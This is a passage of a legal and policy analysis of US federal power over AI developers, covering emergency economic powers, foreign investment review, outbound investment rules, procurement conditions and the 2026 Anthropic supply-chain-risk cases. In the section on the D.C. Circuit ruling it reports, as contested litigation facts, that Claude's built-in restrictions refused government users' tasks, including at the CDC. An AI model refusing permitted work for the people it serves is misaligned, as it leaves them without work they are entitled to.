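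The president is supposed to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance," and must report to it immediately after acting and then every six months. Even so, the 69 emergencies that presidents declared under IEEPA between 1977 and January 2024 lasted nearly nine years on average.

### What the tariff ruling changed

President Trump relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation to impose the tariffs challenged in *Learning Resources*. The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs by six votes to three on February 20, 2026. The six justices in the majority split over the major questions doctrine but agreed on how to read the statute's text.

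They pointed out that raising revenue is not among the nine things the law says a president may do. Congress names duties explicitly when it delegates the power to impose them. IEEPA's power to "regulate" also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so reading the word to include taxes would make part of the law unconstitutional. The government replied that a president who can ban imports entirely must be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The majority rejected the idea that a tariff is a weaker version of a ban, answering that the two differ in kind.

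Under that reasoning, a president who can prohibit a developer's sales to a foreign laboratory cannot instead take 15% of the revenue. Officials also could not order a lesser measure, such as retraining the model, just because they can block the company's foreign sales. The law's text would have to authorize that measure. The majority also treated the lack of any earlier IEEPA tariff as strong evidence that the power did not exist, and a developer could make the same argument against an order controlling how an American company trains its models.

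The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* argues that the case was about more than tariffs, since a later president could have used the same theory to restrict trade for climate reasons. That is a fair warning about the theory, but the ruling was narrower. The majority declined to define the outer limits of "regulate" and left untouched the bans on imports, exports and financial dealings. It also described the listed powers as ways of sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce." That description supports using the law against a developer that sells abroad, but makes it harder to justify using the law to control the developer's work at home.

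### Are AI models "informational materials"?

Even when all the conditions are met, the president may not regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly," the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added this exemption in 1988 through an amendment by Representative Howard Berman that listed publications, films, photographs and similar items. In 1994, Congress extended the exemption to information "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and added CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds to the list.

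Courts have enforced the exemption against a president. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to use IEEPA to remove TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, from American app stores. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions. The government said it was regulating business deals, not videos, but the judges found that cutting off the app would at least indirectly stop people from exchanging informational materials. President Biden withdrew the order before any appeals court ruled, and Congress passed a new law in 2024 to force a sale of TikTok.

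The government's best precedent is *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011). A federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an engineer who sold chemical-industry software to Iranian companies. The court accepted a Treasury Department rule that the exemption protects only material "fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place. Under that rule, a magazine already in print is exempt, but a report written to order for a foreign client is not.

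Under that rule, a chatbot's answers look unprotected, because they do not exist until a customer asks for them. But the Treasury added the words "fully created", which do not appear in the statute. The appeals court deferred to the Treasury's reading, but since *Loper Bright* a court in another circuit would have to interpret the statute itself. An essay or a translation is information in the ordinary sense, and a developer could argue that Congress did not mean to protect a printed encyclopedia while leaving a chatbot's written answer on the same subject unprotected.

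Model weights, by contrast, are a finished file before anyone buys them, so they pass the Treasury's test, and the statute does not say the information must be readable by humans. However, weights mainly make a computer do something. Bullock and colleagues describe them as functional rather than communicative in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. They were discussing free speech, but the point applies just as well here. If every useful digital file were exempt, the government could hardly restrict software sales to Iran, and courts will probably not want that result. Published source code has a better claim than weights to be treated like a book, because programmers do read it.

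The exemption has an exception for exports that the government separately controls on certain security grounds. Officials might therefore put closed weights on the export control list first, which would weaken the developer's argument. But the U.S. Code still defines the exception by citing two sections of an export law that Congress repealed in 2018, so a developer would dispute whether the exception covers newer controls. Listing the weights would also reduce the government's need for IEEPA.

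Officials could also argue that they were restricting a service, not information. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services. The argument works well for rented computing power but less well for a chatbot, whose service is supplying text. Harvard Law Review concludes that IEEPA would have been an "even shakier" basis than export law for the June 2026 order against Anthropic, partly because of the exemption for information.

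### A foreign laboratory that rents American chips

Suppose a Chinese laboratory rents 20,000 chips in Virginia for a training run. Its contract, its prepaid balance and the data it stores on the servers are property in which a foreign national has an interest. If there was evidence that the laboratory had helped hackers, the president could use the cyber emergency to order the cloud company to close the account that day.

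The informational-materials exemption is unlikely to protect the laboratory, because it is renting machines rather than trading in informational materials. The order would also cover chips that stay in the United States, which the November 2026 export rule seems not to cover. Presidents have often barred Americans from dealing with named foreign companies, though not to stop a training run, so the authority for the order is plausible and close to clear.

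### An American developer with foreign users and investors

Suppose an American developer has customers in 80 countries, and a fund in Abu Dhabi owns 3% of its shares. The president could plausibly stop the developer from serving a foreign laboratory with links to hackers. A ban on serving any foreign customers would be harder to justify, because most of them have no connection to the foreign threat, and the developer would also invoke the exemption.

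Bullock and colleagues suggest a subtler use, requiring developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. IEEPA lets the president act through "licenses," and few large developers could afford to give up their foreign revenue, so this could amount to compulsory testing. But the evaluation would have to address the declared foreign threat, so a test of whether the model helps foreign hackers would have a much better chance in court than a test of whether it obeys its developer. Even then, the exemption makes this a strained use of the law.

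The Abu Dhabi fund's shares are foreign property too. If the fund were part of the threat, the president could freeze the shares, stop its dividends or forbid it to invest more. It is less clear whether the fund's stake would let the president freeze the developer's own data centers and models.

The emergency economic powers law can apply to American companies. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of an Illinois charity suspected of supporting terrorism. The charity argued that it was an American corporation and owned its property itself. The court replied that the test is who benefits from the property, not who holds legal title. A developer secretly run for a foreign government could lose on the same reasoning. But a fund that holds 3% of a developer's shares does not control its servers or have a right to use them,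 and Treasury sanctions guidance generally treats a company as blocked only when blocked persons own at least half of it. The legal case for freezing the whole company because of the fund would therefore be weak at best.

### An American developer training at home

The president cannot use the emergency economic powers law to halt or control a training run in which no foreigner has an interest. This would be the case if an American company trained a model in Ohio, on chips it owns, with American money, and did not offer the model abroad. The company may fear foreign spies, and the president may have declared an emergency over them, but neither gives a foreigner an interest in the run. The Senate report on the 1977 bill said that the power to "regulate purely domestic economic transactions would not be granted."

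Government lawyers would look for a foreign connection, and most large developers have some, but these might not help much. A Taiwanese factory that made the chips has no interest in them once the developer has paid. An engineer from India has an interest in their own salary and shares, but not in the model. A foreign bank that lent money against the chips does have an interest in them, so the president could interfere with that loan and perhaps with the chips. The developer could remove the bank's interest by refinancing with an American bank.

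### The cloud proposal

The one proposed rule on AI training that relied on IEEPA concerned foreign customers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 order added a requirement to report those customers' AI training runs, and he notified Congress that he was using IEEPA (*Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate*, 2023). According to Bullock and colleagues, his use of IEEPA was much less controversial than his use of the Defense Production Act.

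The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders in a proposal published on January 29, 2024. It covered companies that rent out computing power on which customers run their own software. They would have had to:

- collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, verify its identity, and keep the records for two years after the account closed;
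- report to the department within 15 days when they learned that a foreign customer's deal could lead to the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity;
- require foreign companies that resell their services to do the same.

Each report would have given the expected amount of computation, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the security around the weights. If the department found that a foreign person or country was misusing American cloud services, it could also have restricted or banned their accounts, for up to a year at a time.

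The proposal exempted American customers whose beneficial owners, meaning people with substantial control or at least 25% ownership, were all American. Cloud companies would still have had to check customers' claims to be American. A Texas startup with a 30% Japanese shareholder would have had to identify that shareholder, but its training runs would have been reportable only if it was training for a foreign person. The proposal would also have covered some American investments abroad. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) gives the example of an American company that invests in a foreign one partly by giving it computing credits, with reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train such a model.

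The department had not decided how large a model had to be to count. BSA, a software industry group, asked for a defined threshold, such as 10^26 operations. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, recommended in its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* that the department start with customer identification alone, since it still had to work out how to judge a model's potential for cyberattacks. This was sensible, because a cloud company can check a passport or a company register far more easily than it can predict what a customer's unfinished model will be able to do.

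The reporting requirement had a plausible, almost clear legal basis. Every covered deal involved a foreign person, and IEEPA expressly allows the president to require reports on such deals. The weakest point was the link to the emergency, because the rule would have covered a foreign bank with no connection to hackers if its model was powerful enough.

AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, which removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports. When Trump continued the cyber emergency in March 2026, the measures listed still included the 2021 order on customer identification, so the department could finish that part of the rule. To bring back the training reports, a president would need a new order but not a new emergency declaration.

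## What control do foreign investment review and outbound investment rules give?

The government can block a foreign investor from buying into an American AI developer, or allow the deal with security conditions. It can also stop Americans from funding AI companies in China. Both powers have a firm legal basis, but they apply only to cross-border investments, so they don't cover a developer that raises its money at home and doesn't invest in restricted countries.

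### Which deals the committee can review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has nine members from across the government, with the Treasury secretary as chair. Its authority comes from section 721 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), one of the few parts that never expire. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), the committee can review:

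- mergers, acquisitions and takeovers that could give a foreigner control of an American business;
- smaller investments in a business involved in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data;
- some real estate deals, such as land purchases near military bases.

Congress extended the committee's review to smaller investments in 2018. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* traces the change partly to a Pentagon report warning that China was avoiding review by taking minority stakes in startups working on AI and other new technologies. The Treasury's regulations set no minimum size for these investments, so the committee can review even a 1% stake if it comes with a board seat or observer, access to unpublished technical information, or a say in decisions about the sensitive technology or data.

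It is not clear whether a frontier developer counts as a sensitive business. The regulations define critical technology mainly by reference to export control lists, and the Commerce Department removed the entry for closed model weights from its list in November 2026. In a 2022 order, President Biden told the committee which risks to consider but did not change the definition, although *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* states that the order identified AI as a critical technology.

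A developer could still qualify if it designs its own advanced chips, which are on the list, or holds health or location data on more than a million people. Most large chatbot companies probably meet the data test. The Commerce Department could also make frontier models count as critical technology for investment review by properly identifying and controlling them as an emerging technology under 50 U.S.C. 4817, the provision it cited against Anthropic in June.

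### From filing to presidential order

Companies usually choose whether to notify the committee. They must file for some deals in which a foreign government is acquiring a substantial interest in a sensitive business, or the business makes critical technology that needs an export license. Many others file because clearance limits what the committee can do later, while an unreported deal stays open to review indefinitely.

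A full review has up to three stages:

1. The committee has 45 days to assess the risk, using a threat analysis from the director of national intelligence.
2. If the risk remains, it has another 45 days to investigate, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances.
3. The president has 15 days to decide.

That adds up to 120 days at most, but companies can restart the process by withdrawing their notice and refiling. In 2025 they withdrew 58 notices during the investigation stage and refiled most of them.

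To block a deal, the president must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might threaten national security, and must also find that other laws are not adequate to deal with the risk. Presidents have blocked 11 deals, four of them for semiconductor companies. The latest order, in January 2026, required HieFo to give up a chip business it had bought from EMCORE in 2024 for about $3 million. HieFo was an American company controlled by a Chinese citizen. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke points out that incorporating in the United States does not protect a foreign-controlled buyer from review.

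An order to sell is only useful if the buyer obeys it. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, which makes audiovisual equipment, but Suirui did not sell it, despite extensions. The Justice Department then asked a court to put Jupiter's assets under a third party's control until a sale. National Law Review calls this the first lawsuit of its kind.

### What the committee can demand in return for approval

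The committee can negotiate or impose conditions on a risky deal, usually in a mitigation agreement, instead of blocking it. It did so for 25 notices in 2025, or 12% of the total, and at the end of the year it was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. In seven other cases, the parties abandoned the deal, either because the committee could not resolve its concerns or because they refused its terms.

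Typical terms include barriers between the investor and sensitive data, a government-approved security director and limits on technology transfer, according to the policy website PolicyRisk. The committee can also require outside audits. Suppose a fund in Abu Dhabi wants 12% of a frontier developer and a seat on its board. The committee could require that:

- the fund's director never sees the model weights or unpublished research;
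- a security officer acceptable to the government decides who can access the weights;
- the weights stay in American data centers;
- an outside auditor checks all this every year and reports to the government.

For a developer that needs the money, this comes close to regulation. The maximum penalty for a violation is the greatest of $5 million, the value of the transaction and the value of the foreign investor's interest, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. A violation involving a $3 billion investment could therefore bring a $3 billion penalty.

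But the conditions have to address a security risk that results from the deal, such as the fund's access to the weights. If the developer's model could already break into power grids before the fund invested, that danger does not result from the deal. The committee therefore has clear authority to control what a foreign investor can see, but requiring the developer to test every new model before release would stretch that authority.

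The parties might agree to such a condition anyway. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, it accepted a national security agreement that gives the president a say over matters such as moving the headquarters. The agreement allowed the deal to go ahead after President Biden had blocked it. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) also reports that senior officials at some agencies have become more willing to question staff recommendations late in a review. A developer waiting for billions of dollars would find it hard to refuse a new demand at that stage.

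### Gulf funds and public shareholders

Gulf state funds already invest in frontier developers. Abu Dhabi's MGX joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024, and the Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's in September 2025. Neither developer has published a mitigation agreement covering these stakes, and CFIUS keeps its reviews confidential.

Two cases involving AI chip companies became public. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the committee had made a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco sell its stake in Rain, an American startup. In March 2025, Cerebras announced that the committee had cleared an investment by G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. The two companies had by then changed the deal so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares. The review had helped delay Cerebras's stock market listing.

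The rights attached to a stake can matter more than its size. For a fund wholly owned by a Gulf government that invests in a developer with sensitive data, the rules work like this:

| What the fund buys | Can the committee review it? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the votes and a board seat | Yes | Yes |
| 4% of the votes and a board observer | Yes | Only if the developer also makes certain export-controlled technology |
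| 4% of the votes, bought on a stock exchange with no special rights | No | No |

The regulations exempt a holding of 10% or less of the votes if it is solely a passive investment. Such a stake in a developer worth $1 trillion could be worth $100 billion. A fund loses the exemption if it plans to influence the company, however small its stake.

Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so foreigners can buy them on the same terms as anyone else. A listing also gives a developer another way to raise money, which makes it easier to turn down foreign investment that comes with government conditions.

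The committee can still review a foreign buyer's attempt to take control of a listed company. In 2018 President Trump blocked Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from taking over the American chip designer Qualcomm. Officials feared that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research spending and let Chinese companies take the lead in mobile networks. The committee can therefore object to a buyer that might weaken an American developer, as well as to one that might steal its technology.

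### American money in Chinese AI

The outbound investment program covers US investments in companies in or closely tied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology. It would also cover an American developer that opened a laboratory in Shanghai to train large models. President Biden ordered the program in August 2023 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and it took effect on January 2, 2025.

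The final rule from the Treasury Department sorts AI investments partly by how much computation the Chinese company used to train its model:

| Training computation | What the American investor must do |
|---|---|
| 10^23 operations or less | Nothing, on size alone |
| More than 10^23, up to 10^25 | Notify the Treasury within 30 days after the deal closes |
| More than 10^25 | Stay out: the deal is prohibited |
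| More than 10^24, mainly on biological sequence data | Stay out: the deal is prohibited |

The outbound investment rule also prohibits investment in a company that intends its AI for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, whatever the model's size. Investors must notify the government of a deal if the company intends a smaller model for cybersecurity or for controlling robots.

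Suppose an American venture capital firm pays $20 million for 5% of a private company in Hangzhou, which has trained a chatbot with 3 × 10^24 operations. That is 30 times the notification threshold but only 30% of the prohibition threshold:

3 × 10^24 ÷ 10^23 = 30

3 × 10^24 ÷ 10^25 = 0.3

The firm can make the investment, but if the deal closes on March 2, the firm must notify the Treasury by April 1. The deal would be prohibited if the company had trained the model mainly on DNA or protein sequences, because 3 × 10^24 is above the lower threshold for biological data. It would also be prohibited if the company were on the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted foreign companies. If the firm instead bought the company's ordinary shares on a stock exchange, it usually wouldn't have to notify anyone.

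These thresholds are low by frontier standards. The 100,000-chip data center described earlier, which needed 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, could train the Hangzhou model in about 21 hours. A training run there would pass the prohibition threshold in less than three days.

Unlike CFIUS, the program lets investors decide for themselves which category a deal belongs in, and the Treasury does not review deals case by case before they close. Officials can therefore attach safety conditions only when they exempt a prohibited deal. The Treasury secretary can grant an exemption on national interest grounds, and could in principle require the Chinese company to test its models in return. If an investor goes ahead with a prohibited deal without an exemption, officials can order it to sell the stake.

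The rule is also unclear about which companies count as developing AI. In 2025 the Treasury contacted the American venture capital firm Benchmark about its investment in Manus, according to Foreign Investment Watch (2025). Manus was a Chinese startup that sold an AI agent built on other companies' models. Under the current rule, using another company's model counts as development only if the user substantially modifies it or does something similar. Manus also moved its legal home to Singapore, and the Treasury struggled to justify its review, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026).

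### The 2025 statute and the proposed ban

Congress put the outbound investment program into law on December 18, 2025, through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defense authorization act. The program no longer has to rely on an emergency declaration, and a challenger could not easily argue that Congress never approved it. The statute is a new title of the DPA but has its own seven-year term, so it should survive if most of the DPA lapses on December 11.

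The COINS Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the covered countries, and supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) notes that Venezuela is covered only while under the Maduro regime. Congress left most of the technical details to the Treasury.

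The Treasury proposed new rules on October 22, 2026. They would drop the compute thresholds and prohibit investment in any covered company that develops an AI system, which the proposal calls a "super intelligence system." The new definition covers anything that runs on a model, including industrial robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. The Hangzhou deal would be illegal under these rules, however small the model was. Rhodium Group attributes the removal of the thresholds to the speed of AI progress, because no single threshold can identify advanced models for long.

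A flat ban would be easier to apply because investors would no longer have to find out how a Chinese company trained its model. But it would also cover many companies that pose no obvious danger, such as a maker of self-driving tractors. Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the proposal would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would still exempt many financial investments, including stock purchases.

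The ban may have little effect on the largest Chinese developers, which have other funding. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) counts only about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, covering chips and AI. That figure leaves out deals that investors abandoned because of the rules, so it does not show how much money the program has kept out of China.

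Comments on the proposal are due by December 7, and the statute requires a final rule by March 13, 2027. The existing thresholds apply until new rules take effect.

### A developer with no foreign deal

Suppose an American developer pays for its data centers with revenue and loans from American banks, and has no investments abroad. Its newest model turns out to be capable of shutting down a power grid. There is no deal for CFIUS to review and no investment for the outbound rules to prohibit, so the government cannot restrain the developer under either law.

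A foreign shareholder would give the government little more control over the model. If the Abu Dhabi fund owned 12% of the developer, the president might be able to make the fund sell its stake, but the developer would still have the model and could release it the same day.

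## How much can the government obtain through contracts and funding conditions?

The government can use contracts to require many things it has no clear power to order, such as tests before release, outside audits, security standards and deadlines for reporting incidents. These terms bind only companies that want its business, and direct federal contracts make up a small part of a leading developer's revenue. The government has far more leverage if it can also drive away a developer's other customers. The Trump administration tried to do that to Anthropic in 2026. One federal court ruled against it, while another upheld a narrower exclusion under a different statute.

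### Why a buyer can demand more than a regulator

A regulator needs a statute behind every duty it imposes. An agency that buys a product needs only the authority to buy it and a seller who accepts the terms. Suppose the Energy Department wants a model for the engineers at a national laboratory. Its contract could require the developer to:

- let government testers measure the hacking ability of each new version before the laboratory uses it;
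- show an outside auditor its security records once a year;
- report any serious incident within 72 hours;
- keep the department's copy of the model on approved servers.

The president can also set terms for all agencies at once. The Procurement Act of 1949 lets the president make purchasing policy to provide an "economical and efficient system." According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, courts generally require only a "reasonably close nexus" between the policy and that goal. In 1979, for example, a federal appeals court let President Carter deny large contracts to companies that broke his wage and price guidelines. The government therefore has clear authority to put safety terms in its contracts to buy AI.

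The inventory also describes a broader clause, which would stop contractors from publishing any sufficiently advanced model until reviewers had found it safe. The clause would amount to a licensing system for every developer with a federal contract, and would cover models that the government never buys. The legal basis for the clause is only plausible. When President Biden used the Procurement Act to require contractors' employees to get vaccinated against COVID-19, three federal appeals courts sided with states that challenged the mandate. A developer could similarly argue that a ban on releasing a consumer product has little to do with efficient purchasing.

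### What the current rules ask for

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets AI purchasing policy for federal agencies. In its April 2025 memo M-25-22, OMB tells agencies to stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. It also calls for contract terms that let agencies keep monitoring a system's performance and risks after they buy it. The memo does not cover AI in national security systems.

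A second memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, carries out President Trump's order on "woke AI." Agencies that buy language models must require them to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and must ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of how the model works. Under the order, agencies are to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

The Energy Department has turned these principles into a standard clause, "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles," which also binds subcontractors at every level. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the department treats compliance as "material" to winning a contract and getting paid. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim about something material can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

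In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms for all Defense Department AI contracts. Under these terms, the department must still obey the law, but the developer cannot add its own limits. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum from June, directs defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. This also applies to subcontractors.

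These rules show that the government can get AI companies to accept detailed terms, but it has mostly used that power to protect its data, shape models' answers and remove limits on use. None of the OMB memos requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them to the public. A later administration could add that requirement without new legislation, but its successor could remove it the same way.

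### Two laws for excluding a supplier

An agency that dislikes a developer's terms can buy from someone else. Two statutes also let officials keep a supplier's technology out of systems that other contractors build or run for the government. Congress passed the first in 2010 out of concern that a global technology industry left the military open to attacks on its networks. The second is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

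| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Defense secretary | Head of any executive agency |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it protects | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
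| Notice to the company | Not required in advance | Required in advance, unless the need is urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review it |

Under either law, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither law lets the government fine a company or stop it from selling to the public.

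### The Anthropic designation

Anthropic had a good record as a supplier. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company had obtained a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which also describes how the relationship broke down. In fall 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about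 Americans. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Besides threatening to use the Defense Production Act, Hegseth warned that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, 2026. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Defense Department would have six months to phase it out.

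A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Read literally, this ban would have stopped a cloud company that served the Army from renting chips to Anthropic for any purpose.

The formal justification came afterwards. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a four-page memo dated March 2 that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Hegseth signed a determination under section 3252 the next day and made another under section 4713, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think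 we are very close here."

By then civilian agencies had begun to comply with Trump's announcement. The Treasury stopped using Claude, and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders. On March 9, Anthropic filed one lawsuit in California and another in the D.C. Circuit.

### The ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She accepted that the Defense Department could choose any AI supplier, but held that these measures went far beyond that.

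Lin found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the section did not authorize Hegseth to ban contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. The department also admitted procedural errors. Its records did not describe any less intrusive measure it had considered.

Lin found that the measures were retaliation for public criticism, which violates the First Amendment. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press." Officials had also accepted the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk.

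Anthropic also had a right to be heard before the government blacklisted it, and a hearing might have corrected the memo's main technical claim. The company showed, without contradiction, that it cannot access, change or switch off a copy of Claude running on the department's systems. A new version has to pass the department's tests before it replaces the old one. Government lawyers argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws, but conceded that this is true of any developer's model.

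Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason for the military to buy from someone else, but it does not explain why the housing finance agency also had to stop using Claude.

### The ruling for the Defense Department

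The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government, and in April it refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military AI purchases during a war. The department reaffirmed its decision on June 3, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, and Anthropic challenged the reaffirmation too.

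On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote that the department had ample grounds to doubt that Claude would work as needed. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and they had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation.

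Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He reasoned that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond. In his view, the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for advocating AI regulation.

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes, and an American company fits the term "any person" much more easily than "an adversary." But the judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts. The government kept citing one case of refused requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Lin also found that Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's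 use in the overseas operation.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling is weakest in how it fits the text of section 4713. The phrase "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests it refers to hidden or hostile interference. But Anthropic disclosed its limits and negotiated over them for months. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Judge Henderson, who dissented, had called the department's action "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

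The ruling could affect other developers, because they also train their models to refuse some requests. If an agency can treat such refusals as a supply-chain risk, it could threaten to exclude almost any developer. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. A defense secretary could exclude a developer over a safety measure that a future testing agency might want to require.

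### Where the cases stand

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

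For now, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's judgment covers the broader measures, including the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The government was expected to fight that judgment, according to the Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The government's appeal of the March order was already on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

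The government clearly has the power to exclude a supplier for hidden sabotage. One appeals court panel has supported using that power against a developer that openly refuses a contract term, so this use is plausible under section 4713, but it requires a strained reading of section 3252.

### What a condition may not buy

Under the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine, the government may decide what it pays for, but it may not use the payment to control what a company says elsewhere. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government forbid abortion counseling within a family-planning program that it funded. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the requirement made them profess a belief as their own, which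 affected even work they paid for themselves.

The doctrine lets an agency specify how the version of a model it buys should answer questions, but would not let it make the developer stop campaigning for AI regulation. A clause requiring the developer's public chatbot to follow the government's neutrality principles would be a harder case, because courts have not settled to what extent a model's answers are its developer's speech. The clause would still be vulnerable to legal challenge because it would reach well outside the funded work.

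A contract term about testing or weight security raises fewer free-speech problems because it mainly regulates conduct, but its connection to the purchase still matters. An agency can easily explain why it wants to test a model its staff will use, but would have more trouble explaining why a contract for office software should let it inspect an unrelated model for designing proteins.

### Grants, loans, chip subsidies and land

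The president has less freedom to attach conditions to grants than to contracts, because the Constitution gives the spending power to Congress. Agencies still have considerable discretion in running grant programs. The Biden administration, for example, tied federal research funding to a framework under which companies that make synthetic DNA screen their customers. A similar condition could require a university to test a biological AI model it trains with federal money, but would have little effect on a frontier developer that pays for its own research.

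The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidize chip factories. Congress wrote some of the conditions itself, including a ten-year limit on expanding chip production in China. The Commerce Department added others, such as a child-care plan from any company asking for more than $150 million. It could therefore plausibly ask a future recipient to keep better records of who buys its chips. But this money goes mainly to manufacturers, and changing the terms of a signed award would normally need the recipient's consent. (The administration's conversion of Intel's grants into shares raises questions about government ownership, which a later section covers.)

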